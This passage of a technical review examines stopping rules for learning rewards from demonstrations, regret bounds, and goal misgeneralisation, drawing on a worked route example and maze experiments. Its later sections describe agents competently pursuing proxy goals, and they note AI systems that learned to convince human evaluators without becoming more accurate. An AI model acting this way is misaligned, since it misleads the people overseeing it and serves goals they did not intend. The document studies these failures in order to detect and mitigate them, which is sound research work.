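The rank j needs some care. With 200 samples, the obvious estimate of the 95% quantile is the 190th smallest value, but that estimate will often be too low, and a learner that underestimates its regret stops too soon. The remedy comes from Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who read off a value further up the list. Let ν be the true quantile. Each independent sample falls below ν with probability α, so the number of samples below ν follows a binomial distribution.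 The jth smallest sample is at least ν exactly when no more than j − 1 samples fall below ν. Therefore

P(ν ≤ jth smallest sample) = P(Binomial(N, α) ≤ j − 1).

The learner wants the smallest j that makes this probability at least 1 − δ, with δ = 0.05. Approximating the binomial by a normal distribution with mean Nα and variance Nα(1 − α) leads to the formula in both papers,

j = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉,

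in which z is 1.645 for 95% confidence and the brackets mean rounding up. For N = 200 and α = 0.95 the sum is 190 + 1.645 × 3.08 − 0.5, or 194.6. The learner reads off the 195th smallest value, which is the sixth largest.

By the exact binomial formula, the 195th value is at least ν with probability 93.8%, slightly short of the target, and a strict 95% needs the 196th. The error comes from subtracting ½, a standard correction for replacing a count with a continuous curve. The count here runs up to j − 1, so the formula should add the ½ instead. A difference of one place in 200 will seldom change a decision. Dependence between samples could matter more, because the derivation assumes independent draws, while each step of a random walk starts from the one before. Brown and Niekum reduced the dependence by keeping only every 20th step.

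Both 1 − δ and α are set to 95%, but they account for different sources of error. The value of 1 − δ accounts for having too few samples, which more computing time can fix. The value of α accounts for the learner's uncertainty about the reward, which only more demonstrations can reduce. Neither accounts for a wrong prior or a wrong model of the expert.

### The route example again

With four candidate rewards, the exact quantile is easy to find without sampling. Suppose again that every demonstration starts at A and the expert takes the detour. From the first demonstration on, the MAP policy is to take the detour from A and cross the lava from B. If m = 4 and l = 10, the best policy has an expected return of −2.1, the MAP policy −2.4 and a random policy −3.2, so the MAP policy's nEVD is 0.3/1.1, or about 0.27. If m = 1, the MAP policy is wrong at both places and falls short of the best policy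 by exactly twice as much as a random policy does.

| m | l | nEVD of the MAP policy | Probability after 2 detours | After 3 detours | After 6 detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.00 | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.732 | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| 4 | 10 (the truth) | 0.27 | 0.183 | 0.194 | 0.200 |
| | | **95% quantile** | 2.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

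After two detours, the rewards with m = 1 still have a combined probability of 0.085, which is more than 5%, so the quantile is 2.00. The third detour lowers their probability to 0.028, so the quantile drops to 0.27.

A learner with ε = 0.3 stops here, correctly, since its true normalised regret is 0.27. Yet it has learned nothing about lava, and its policy still crosses lava when it starts from B. The bound certifies performance averaged over starting states, and an agent that starts at B only 5% of the time can perform acceptably without knowing the penalty for lava. If it started there 1% of the time, the bound would settle at about 0.06, low enough to stop even with ε = 0.1.

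With ε = 0.2, the learner keeps asking for demonstrations, however many detours from A it sees. A patience rule would have stopped on the same data with the same policy. The regret rule does not stop because it accounts for the 20% chance that lava carries a large penalty.

A demonstration at B makes the MAP policy optimal, but it doesn't always lower the bound immediately. If the expert crosses the mud from B after six detours from A, the bound falls to 0.1. If the same demonstration comes after only three detours, the bound rises to 1.9, even though the policy has just become optimal. An expert who doesn't much mind mud would also cross it from B, so the demonstration raises the probability of m = 1 from 0.028 to 0.07, back above the 5% threshold. One more detour from A then lowers the bound to 0.1.

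The learner could also have met ε = 0.2 without any demonstration from B. Trinh and colleagues note that the rule can assess any policy, although they used the MAP policy in their experiments. After three detours from A, the policy "detour from A, mud from B" has a 95% quantile of 0.1, because crossing mud unnecessarily loses little reward if the penalty for lava turns out to be small. Brown and Niekum demonstrated this kind of hedging on a small board with white and red squares. They started from the policy for the most likely reward and changed one action at a time, as long as each change reduced the value-at-risk. The final policy avoided red squares, which the single demonstration had shown to be worse than white ones without showing how much worse. In the route example, the hedging policy happens to be optimal, but adopting it gives the learner no new information about l.

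Value-at-risk also ignores how bad outcomes beyond the quantile are. If the prior probability of l = 10 is 0.01 instead of 0.2, then after three detours the rewards under which the MAP policy loses anything have a combined probability below 0.04. The 95% quantile is therefore 0, and the learner stops at any ε. The quantile would be 0 even if the larger lava penalty were 10,000. Brown and Niekum mention conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst cases, as a possible replacement. It would reflect the size of the loss, but the probability it assigns to that loss would still depend on the prior.

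Brown and Niekum deleted duplicate state-action pairs because they found that the posterior could become unbalanced when some pairs occurred much more often than others. In the route example, every detour from A after the first would then have no effect. The probability of m = 1 would remain at 0.23 and the bound at 2.00, so a learner that saw only A would never stop at any ε below 2. Deleting duplicates is safer than the behaviour in the table, but it discards evidence if the expert sometimes makes mistakes, since six detours in a row are then better evidence than one.

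### Does the bound hold?

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random boards of 81 squares, using 100-step demonstrations and measuring regret in raw units. The 95% value-at-risk bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and it was at least as high as the true regret in 98% of cases. Trinh and colleagues ran a similar test on boards of 25 squares with four features, but they normalised regret. Their bounds came close to zero within five or six single-state demonstrations and were correct on almost all the boards.

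These are good results, but the test on 81 squares favoured the method. Brown and Niekum drew the true reward at random from the family of rewards over which the learner's prior was uniform. If the prior and the model of the expert are right, a 95% bound should hold at least about 95% of the time, so the experiment mainly confirms that the computation works. It doesn't show what happens when the expert's reward is of a kind the prior makes improbable, as in the version of the route example where a high penalty for lava had a prior probability of 0.01.

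A second experiment tested whether the bound could be used to separate good policies from bad ones. Brown and Niekum used one demonstration of collision-free driving in a simulator to rank three ready-made policies. One avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, one stayed on the road but ignored other cars, and one tried to hit them. Their value-at-risk bounds were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, which is the correct order. A worst-case bound that only compared feature totals ranked the safe policy last. The demonstrator had changed lanes at random, so the safe policy's preference for one lane made its totals differ from the demonstration's. Collisions mattered far more but were too rare to affect the totals much.

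### Against patience and a held-out set

Trinh and colleagues ran their main experiments in four simulated domains. Two had a finite number of states: a gridworld and a highway with traffic. The other two were continuous: a lunar lander and "lavaworld", in which a robot must reach a goal smoothly without touching a pit of lava.

Trinh and colleagues tried their own rule with ε from 0.1 to 0.5 and the patience rule with p from 1 to 5. A third rule put every ith demonstration into a held-out set, with i from 3 to 7, and stopped when the MAP policy matched the expert's action in every held-out case. For both the patience rule and the held-out rule, which served as baselines, they used the two settings that gave the best trade-off between accuracy and number of demonstrations.

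They measured accuracy by the F1 score,

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN)).

A true positive (TP) is a declaration of sufficiency when the regret is at most ε, a false positive (FP) is a declaration when the regret is above ε, and a false negative (FN) is a failure to declare sufficiency when the regret is at most ε. The score is 1 if there are no false positives or false negatives.

| Compared with the regret rule | F1 score | Demonstrations, finite domains | Demonstrations, continuous domains |
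|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | significantly lower | fewer (median difference 12%) | significantly more |
| Held-out set | no significant difference | significantly more | significantly more |

In the finite domains, the regret rule had an F1 score near 1 at every threshold. The patience rule tended to stop too early there, which saved some demonstrations but considerably reduced accuracy. In the continuous domains, it could also stop too late. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator's reward is more ambiguous in those domains, so the MAP reward keeps changing and the baselines keep requesting demonstrations.

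The held-out set was about as accurate as the regret rule, so the reason to prefer the regret rule is that it needs fewer demonstrations, at least 25% fewer in the finite domains. This is partly because the learner does not learn from held-out demonstrations, and partly because the held-out rule requires an exact match even where a different action would be almost as good.

The comparison with patience was somewhat uneven because the F1 score depends on ε, which the regret-bound rule uses and the patience rule does not. A patience above five would presumably have raised the F1 score in the finite domains and eliminated the 12% saving.

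The experiments also don't establish why the patience rule made its mistakes. Trinh and colleagues suggest that consecutive demonstrations may have been too similar, but the demonstrations came from random states, and they didn't measure the similarity. In a smaller experiment with ε = 0.5, they gave the learner either only ambiguous demonstrations or only informative ones. The learner requested more demonstrations when they were ambiguous, as it should. However, they ran this experiment only with their own rule, and running the patience rule on the same two sets would have tested their explanation directly. A simpler explanation also fits the results. With p as low as one or two, a wrong policy can easily stay unchanged by chance over that many random demonstrations.

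In the first of two extensions to the simulations, the learner chose the states for the demonstrations, using a method from *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that finds the starting state with the highest value-at-risk. After three detours from A in the route example, the 95% quantile of the raw regret is 0 for an agent starting at A and 6 for one starting at B, so the learner would ask for a demonstration from B. In the two finite domains, choosing states this way reduced the proportion of states the learner needed by about 13%, with no loss of accuracy.

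The second extension is for a user who already has a safe but mediocre policy, and it replaces regret with percentage improvement over that policy. F1 scores were between 0.95 and 1.00. The formula divides the gain in return by the old policy's return, which works only if that return is positive. In the route example all returns are negative, so raising the return from −3.2 to −2.1 would count as an improvement of −34%. Adding a constant to every reward can also change the percentage without changing which policy is better.

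### The price of doing without a prior

Guarantees on the regret of a learned policy existed long before this rule. Abbeel and Ng's original analysis of apprenticeship learning included one, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from its true mean. Brown and Niekum give it as

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ),

where m is the number of demonstrations, k is the number of features and γ is the discount. Trinh and colleagues calculated that at a threshold of 0.1 it requires 1,624,056 demonstrations. A later bound by Syed and Schapire requires 3,654,126. At a threshold of 0.5 the numbers are 64,963 and 146,166.

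The older bound requires so many demonstrations because it grows with the squares of 1/(1 − γ) and 1/ε. With γ = 0.95, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² alone is 400, and halving ε quadruples the total. The published figures follow exactly from k = 4, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, but only if ε is in raw units of return. The regret rule's ε is normalised, so the comparison is not quite like for like. Correcting for this still leaves the older bound too high. With rewards scaled as in these experiments and one feature per board square, a random policy's regret is at most about 28. Even at that maximum, a normalised threshold of 0.1 would require about 2,000 demonstrations, while the expert could demonstrate every square on these boards in far fewer.

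The older bounds are larger, but they hold for any feature weights and require neither a prior nor a Boltzmann model. They depend only on how often the expert encounters each feature, not on what the expert's individual choices reveal. The Bayesian bound is smaller because it is calculated using those choices as evidence, discounting rewards that would make them improbable. It therefore depends on the prior and the likelihood, and a user who doubts either should doubt the bound to the same extent.

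### Human teachers

Trinh and colleagues also tested the three rules on 11 people, who taught a simulated agent one state-action pair at a time. Each participant did six rounds, one for each combination of rule and environment, without knowing which rule was running. They were given a reward function for the gridworld and made up their own for driving. The settings were ε = 0.3, p = 3 and i = 5. After each round, participants saw the learned policy and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched the policy or reward they had intended.

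| | Regret rule | Patience | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld: proportion of states needed | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Gridworld: mean rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: proportion of states needed | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Driving: mean rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The regret rule needed significantly fewer states than either alternative in both environments. It also had the highest mean ratings, but those differences were not significant (p was between 0.05 and 0.1). With 11 people, the ratings are weak evidence either way. Trinh and colleagues may have weakened this evidence further by using the Kruskal-Wallis test, which treats the groups as independent, although the same people rated all three rules. A test for repeated measurements could have accounted for some people rating everything higher than others.

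The patience rule used slightly fewer demonstrations than the regret rule in the simulated gridworld and driving tasks, but at least twice as many with people. Trinh and colleagues' regret rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from the simulated expert, and they suspect that people picked informative states. If so, this would have made the patience rule stop later, because an informative demonstration tends to change the policy and reset the rule's counter. People's occasional mistakes could have reset it too. Which stopping rule needs fewer demonstrations seems to depend on who provides them.

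The ratings are also the closest these experiments come to checking the expert's intention, but they are a weak check because participants judged the policy in the environment where they had taught it. Someone who had taught the agent in the route example would have been shown a detour from A and lava from B, and might have noticed the lava. On a larger board, a mistake in a rarely visited corner is easy to miss.

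### Later work on when to stop

Few studies test the regret rule directly, though some use similar criteria. Bajgar and colleagues use almost the same one, that regret should be below ε with probability at least 1 − δ under the posterior, but they use it to judge how the learner selects its questions. Their learners stopped after a fixed number of demonstrations. They also proved that a learner that selects its questions by their method meets the criterion after a finite expected number of demonstrations, even with a Boltzmann expert who makes mistakes. A learner that receives whatever the teacher shows has no such guarantee, as the endless detours from A illustrate. Their formula for the number of demonstrations is of no use for planning, since it gives about 700 billion for 25 squares, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.95, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. In their experiments, however, the variant that gives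 more weight to frequently visited states met the criterion with ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 single-state demonstrations, on a board of 100 squares with two starting squares.

*APRICOT* (2024) comes closer to using regret as a stopping rule. It describes a system that asks a user about their preferences before planning a task. The system makes one plan for each candidate preference and measures how much worse each plan is than the best alternative under every other candidate. It stops asking when some plan's *expected* shortfall is below ε. Bounding the expectation is more lenient than bounding the 95% quantile. After three detours from A in the route example, the MAP policy's expected raw regret is about 0.09, and the 95% quantile in the same units is 0.3.

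After stopping, the system accepts the plan that passed the test and, "by proxy", the preference that generated it. Accepting the plan doesn't justify accepting the preference. In the route example, the system would choose a policy with acceptable regret and also report that the penalty for lava is 2. Low regret is a reason to carry out the plan, but other candidate preferences may be just as probable, and the differences between them may not matter for this task.

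Many studies avoid deciding when to stop by fixing the amount of teaching in advance. In the user study of *CRED* (2026), 25 participants each answered six questions per task about which behaviour they preferred, and on a tabletop task the learned reward had a median correlation of 0.97 with the true one. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared its methods after ten questions. A fixed number makes methods easy to compare, but outside the laboratory nobody has the true reward to check against, and six questions could be too many for one user and too few for another. Robot builders sometimes use the teacher's workload to decide instead. In *RoboCopilot* (2025), a person takes over whenever the robot needs correcting, and data collection could in practice stop once the person needed to intervene less often. This measures performance more directly than a patience counter does, since a person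 steps in only when something looks wrong, but it covers only the situations in which the person has watched the robot work.

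## Checking what a low-regret policy does in new situations

A policy with low regret under the intended reward earns almost as much of that reward as the best possible policy. It therefore serves the expert's goal in the environment where its regret was measured, whatever reward the learner used to compute the policy. The same policy may still pursue the wrong goal, although this sounds contradictory.

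A policy can have low regret and still fail because regret depends on the reward used to calculate it, how often each situation occurs, and the dynamics. The reward may have been only an estimate, a rare situation may have had little effect on the average, or the situations or dynamics may have changed since the calculation.

### What a regret figure leaves out

A learner that computes regret under the reward it has just optimised always gets zero. In the route example, a learner that has seen only detours from A infers that l = 2, so even checking A and B separately would not show that crossing the lava is a mistake. The value-at-risk bound avoids this circularity by using the whole posterior.

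Under the true reward, this learner's policy has an nEVD of 0.27, because it loses 6 on each journey from B and only 5% of journeys start there. The nEVD rises as that share grows. If a share q of journeys start at B, the policy loses 6q on average. A random policy loses 1 from A and 3 from B, which averages 1 + 2q, so the nEVD is 6q/(1 + 2q).

| Share of journeys starting at B | nEVD of "detour from A, lava from B" |
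|---|---|
| 5% | 0.27 |
| 5.6% | 0.30 |
| 25% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.50 |
| 100% | 2.00 |

An increase from 5% to 5.6% uses up the margin at ε = 0.3. Once a quarter of journeys start at B, the policy does no better than tossing a coin at each place.

A change in the dynamics can make a policy suboptimal even if it was optimal from both A and B. Suppose a landslide diverts the detour from A so that it leads to B instead of the goal. The policy that takes the detour from A and the mud from B used to be optimal, but from A it now incurs a total penalty of 2 + 4 = 6 (ignoring the discount), while crossing the mud directly incurs 4. The lava-crossing policy incurs 12. No test before the landslide could have measured these losses, because the routes that incur them did not exist.

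Regret also doesn't show whether a policy does harm, even if the reward, the situations and the dynamics are all correct. It measures the distance from the best possible performance, and a policy can fall short of the best without doing any harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes comparing the agent's return with a "baseline value", the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that falls below the baseline does more harm than good, but the harm may be far from catastrophic, as when a robot knocks over a vase. To grade the harm, the paper adds an "orthogonal value", the expected return of a very simple sequence of states that has no connection with human preferences, such as states drawn uniformly at random. The degree of catastrophe depends on how far performance has fallen from the baseline towards the orthogonal value.

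The route example shows how little we can learn about this from nEVD. Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 5 to the user. The optimal policy then has a return of 2.9 per journey and the lava-crossing policy 2.6, so both are better than not travelling. If reaching the goal is worth only 2.2, the returns fall to 0.1 and −0.2, and the user would be better off without the lava-crossing agent. Every route reaches the goal, so changing its value doesn't change any regret, and the lava-crossing policy's nEVD is 0.27 in both cases.

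### Many policies pass the same threshold

The route example has four deterministic policies. Under the true reward, they score as follows.

| From A | From B | nEVD | nEVD if every journey starts at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| detour | mud | 0 | 0 |
| detour | lava | 0.27 | 2.0 |
| mud | mud | 1.73 | 0 |
| mud | lava | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Two of the four policies pass the threshold of ε = 0.3, but they take different actions at B, where one of them is twice as bad as a random policy. The policy that crosses mud from both places fails the threshold badly but is optimal at B.

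The number of passing policies grows quickly with the number of rare situations. Imagine an agent that handles all the common situations well and can also meet 20 rare ones. Each rare situation offers one right and one wrong choice, and each wrong choice adds 0.05 to the nEVD. At ε = 0.3 the agent may get up to six of them wrong, and the number of policies with at most six mistakes is

C(20, 0) + C(20, 1) + … + C(20, 6) = 60,460

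out of 2^20 = 1,048,576. Nearly two thirds of these make all six mistakes that the threshold allows. For any particular rare situation, about 28% of the passing policies get it wrong, and two passing policies can disagree in as many as 12 of the 20.

Some disagreement between good policies is harmless. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, study a mouse looking for cheese on an empty board of 11 by 11 squares. Any policy that always moves the mouse closer to the cheese is optimal. If the mouse and cheese are in opposite corners, an optimal policy can take any of 184,756 shortest routes.

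A learner can therefore perform well without matching one particular policy, and a learner whose policy keeps changing hasn't necessarily failed. At ε = 0.3, a learner in the route example could keep switching between mud and lava at B and still pass throughout.

Passing the threshold also doesn't show which of the passing policies the learner has found. This matters because a single wrong belief about the reward can cause wrong choices in many rare situations, and if those situations later become common together, the policy fails in all of them. It would matter less if the mistakes were scattered at random, since a change of circumstances would then be as likely to make well-handled situations common as badly handled ones.

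### Competent behaviour towards the wrong goal

An agent may remain capable in a new situation but pursue a proxy goal that favoured nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Paul Christiano, who in 2018 distinguished "benign" failures, in which an agent is merely incompetent in a new situation, from "malign" ones, in which it competently pursues something unintended. Papers by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues introduced the term in 2022, with demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks).

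The best-known demonstration used the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles but ignored the coin and ran to the end, as *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts. In another experiment, the training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected all the keys, although it could use only half of them.

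The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which the goal that people give the system is a poor proxy. As an example, it describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators without making the answers more accurate. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agent was correctly rewarded for getting the coin, but the training levels gave it no reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. Demonstrations that all start at A have the same defect. The reward with l = 2 is a proxy goal because it favours the same choice as the true reward from A but a different one from B.

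*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the extreme case, in which training cannot separate two goals. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies under every distribution of situations used in training. It also proves that if the objectives diverge badly outside training, and the training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, the method may return an agent that pursues the wrong objective in new situations.

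Their example is a model that learns from an engineer's labels which pieces of code are correct. Even if every label is right, predicting whether the code is correct and predicting what the engineer would say fit the data equally well. The two objectives diverge on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The proof assumes that the training method does not favour any agent over others that do equally well in training. Real methods do favour some of these agents, but not necessarily those that pursue the intended goal.

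### How rare is too rare?

Training usually includes at least a few situations that distinguish the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what happens when such situations are rare. They consider an environment with many "levels", such as mazes with different walls and cheese positions, and a policy that can see which level it is in. They classify the levels for a given true goal and proxy goal.

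- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses more than C under the true goal.

Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Theorem 1 shows that if α ≤ ε, some policy comes within ε of the best possible training return, but in deployment it is optimal for the proxy goal and falls more than βC short of the best possible true return.

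The proof is by construction. On each non-distinguishing level, the policy does whatever is best for the proxy goal, which loses nothing under the true goal. On each distinguishing level, it also follows the proxy goal, but in a way that loses more than C under the true goal. No loss can exceed 1, so the policy's average loss in training is at most α, and so at most ε. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels, so its average loss there is more than βC.

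To apply this to the route example, treat A and B as two levels and rescale the returns so that the detour earns 1, mud 0.75 and lava 0. The proxy goal is the reward with l = 2. Here α is 0.05, and the lava-crossing policy loses 0.75 at B, which averages to 0.0375 in training. It therefore passes at ε = 0.05. If every journey in deployment starts at B, it loses the full 0.75. (This ε is a shortfall on the rescaled returns, not an nEVD.)

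The condition α ≤ ε is sufficient but not necessary, because regret depends on how often a mistake occurs multiplied by how much return it loses. The lava-crossing policy would pass at ε = 0.05 as long as B made up no more than about 6.7% of journeys. The theorem shows only that a near-optimal policy with the wrong goal exists, not that a learner will find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they do not model inductive bias, a learner's tendency to find some solutions rather than others. A learner that optimised the training return exactly would handle the distinguishing levels correctly however rare they were, but in practice training stops short of exact optimisation.

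### Replacing the average with the worst case

The proposed remedy is to judge a policy by its worst-case regret. For each policy, an imagined adversary picks the mixture of levels on which the policy's expected regret is highest. The learner then looks for the policy with the smallest maximum, an objective known as minimax regret. By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the smallest possible maximum is also within ε of optimal on any mixture of levels it meets in deployment.

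Because the policy observes which level it is in, one policy can be optimal on all of them, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse: a policy that stays within ε of optimal on every mixture must satisfy the worst-case criterion. These results follow mostly from the definition, and the difficulty is finding such a policy.

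Far fewer policies pass the worst-case criterion. If the route agent must have an nEVD of at most 0.3 from each starting place, only "detour from A, mud from B" qualifies. In the example with 20 rare situations, a random policy chooses wrongly half the time, so a wrong choice has an nEVD of 2 in the situation where it is made. So only one of the 1,048,576 deterministic policies passes, instead of 60,460.

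Training an agent to maximise worst-case return can fail when some levels are impossible, because an adversary that minimises return will choose those levels. In a maze where walls surround the cheese, for example, every policy earns nothing, so the agent has nothing to learn. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that regret is low both on levels the agent has mastered and on levels nobody could solve, so an adversary that maximises regret chooses levels that are difficult but possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried minimising return in one maze environment. In most runs, about 80% of the levels that the adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents failed even on levels where the proxy and the true goal agreed.

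Theorem 2 gives a weaker guarantee if the policy cannot observe everything relevant about its level. For example, a level might have two identical doors with a prize worth 1 behind one of them. No policy can guarantee an expected regret below 0.5 there, so the lowest achievable maximum regret across all levels is at least 0.5. If it is exactly 0.5, the criterion also accepts a policy that loses 0.5 on every other level, including levels where the best action is clear from what it observes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add this gap to their bound and note that a refined criterion that also reduces regret on the other levels could remove it.

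### Three experiments in mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained neural networks to control a mouse in three kinds of maze.

- In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. Levels with the cheese in that corner are non-distinguishing.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy goal is to reach a dish. Levels with the cheese on the dish are non-distinguishing.
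- In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs a key for every chest, and only chests earn a reward. The proxy goal also values keys. With 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals favour similar behaviour. With 10 keys and 3 chests, a mouse that values keys for their own sake makes long detours to collect more than it needs.

They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. Agents trained with the standard method, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, failed until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough.

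The agents scored well on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels they did well by the standard of the proxy goal, although no agent had ever received the proxy reward, so they had not simply failed to learn. Their average score over the training mixture would have made them look successful.

These figures don't establish a percentage that is safe in general. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2% was enough in CoinRun. In Cheese on a Dish, the result also depended on the format of the network's input. In the main experiments, the input included six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. With a single copy of each, even the standard method was fairly robust at small percentages. The extra copies made the dish more prominent without changing the task or the reward, which made the standard method much more likely to fail.

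Longer training helped a little. At a share of 0.1% in Cheese on a Dish, agents trained by the standard method gradually stopped failing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, since longer training should reduce ε. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps left them less robust than agents trained by most adversarial methods were within 200 million.

The adversary in these experiments is a program that stores levels on which the agent's regret seems high and trains the agent on them. One method, PLR, can only store levels drawn from the random mixture. Another, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels, for example by moving a wall. In the main experiments, its edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. Estimating regret requires a value for the best possible return on each level. The program used either the exact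 value, which a graph algorithm can compute for these mazes, or the best return the agent had achieved on that level so far.

| | Standard method succeeds from about | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 10% | all versions succeed at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | 1% | succeeds at shares where the standard method fails |
| Keys and Chests | 10% | helps with exact regret; ACCEL with estimated regret does worse than the standard method |

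ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000. The adversary usually made these levels much more common than they were in the underlying mixture. In the two cheese environments, this increased the time for a training run from roughly 40 to 80 minutes.

The failure in Keys and Chests came from the regret estimate. When chests are scarce, the agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance. The best return so far then underestimates what is possible, so levels where the agent does badly appear to leave no room for improvement. The adversary therefore passes over the levels that the agent most needs. This seems to have affected ACCEL more than PLR because ACCEL's edits gave the wrong estimates more influence over its training levels.

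Adversarial training also helps little if distinguishing levels never appear. When their share was 0%, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also placed the cheese in 122 positions in a single maze, and some agents that did well overall still failed at particular positions. An average over distinguishing levels can therefore hide failures, just as an average over all levels can.

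### Which of the passing policies does training produce?

Theorem 1 leaves open whether training tends to find the policy with the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues suggested a preference for simple solutions as the main cause of goal misgeneralisation, and "go to the corner" is simpler than "go to the cheese, wherever it is". Elliott and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical theory. They measure the complexity of a policy by its local learning coefficient, λ, which is roughly how precisely the network's parameters must be set to keep the regret close to its current level. For an idealised Bayesian learner that has seen n episodes, a simpler policy with higher regret wins as long as

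difference in λ > (n / log n) × difference in regret.

If the two policies differ in λ by 200 and the simpler policy's regret is higher by 0.1, the learner switches to the better policy after about 20,000 episodes. If the simpler policy's regret is higher by only 0.01, the switch takes about 250,000 episodes. A mistake that adds 0.5 to an episode's regret raises the average regret by 0.1 if it occurs in 20% of episodes and by 0.01 if it occurs in 2%. Making the situations that distinguish the policies ten times rarer therefore means the learner keeps the simpler policy more than ten times as long.

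The researchers tested the theory on the mouse with the empty board. In many runs the policy changed in abrupt stages. The mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the top left corner, passing through the cheese only if that required no detour, and finally went straight to the cheese. The estimates of λ averaged 28, 126 and 329 in these stages. The policy could stay the same for a long time during the corner-seeking stage, even though the cheese was in a random place in more than half of the episodes. A developer who stopped training then would have had a stable policy with the wrong goal.

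That policy's regret was still clearly above the minimum, so a strict enough limit on regret would have rejected it. The experiment therefore supports the preference for simplicity more directly than it explains failures at low regret. The theory describes an idealised learner, and Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that exactly how it relates to ordinary neural network training is still unknown.

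Factors other than simplicity also influence what a policy does in new situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on one goal object, and the others trained on one and then another. Each training maze contained a single object, so training didn't determine what an agent should do when it had a choice. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

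The choices were systematic. Brown and Young gave each object a score and used the difference between two scores to predict how often an agent would choose one object over the other. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and a cross was the most influential shape. An agent trained to reach a red cross would therefore tend to seek crosses more than red objects in new situations, although seeking either would have earned the full reward in training.

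Agents also continued to favour features of their first goal after training on a second, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, swapping the order of training could significantly change the final preferences. Low regret on the latest task is therefore weak evidence about the preferences an agent acquired earlier. Because the agents' choices were regular, a tester can use a limited number of tests to predict much of what an agent will do elsewhere. The predictions were still wrong for about one pair in ten, and the agents were small networks in simple mazes.

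### Testing a policy learned from demonstrations

The agents in these maze experiments learned from a reward signal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that this signal remains reliable on distinguishing levels and that the agent can train on such levels once the adversary has found them. Someone who teaches by demonstration usually has no such signal. An adversary that searched the route example for high regret under the learner's most probable reward (l = 2) would find none at B.

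The adversary could use a posterior over rewards to look for the starting place with the highest value-at-risk, which is how Trinh and colleagues chose where to ask for a demonstration. This would lead it to B, unless the prior made l = 10 too improbable. A trained network that outputs only actions provides no comparable distribution over the goals it might have learned instead.

The alternative is to put the agent in the unusual situation and ask the expert to judge what it does. Testing from B would immediately reveal the lava crossing, without anyone having to write down a reward. But someone has to think of B, and there has to be a simulator or a safe place to test it. For cases where the distinguishing situations can't be tested before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to another 2024 paper by Trinh and different co-authors, in which the agent detects that a situation is unfamiliar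 and asks an expert what to do, with a penalty for each request.

If a policy has low regret in every situation on a stated list, it has low regret for any mixture of those situations, provided the dynamics stay the same. This is much stronger than low average regret, and may be enough for someone who only needs the agent to act well within the list. It still doesn't determine the reward, because an agent that takes the detour from A and goes through the mud from B would have low regret whether the penalty for crossing lava was 5 or 500.

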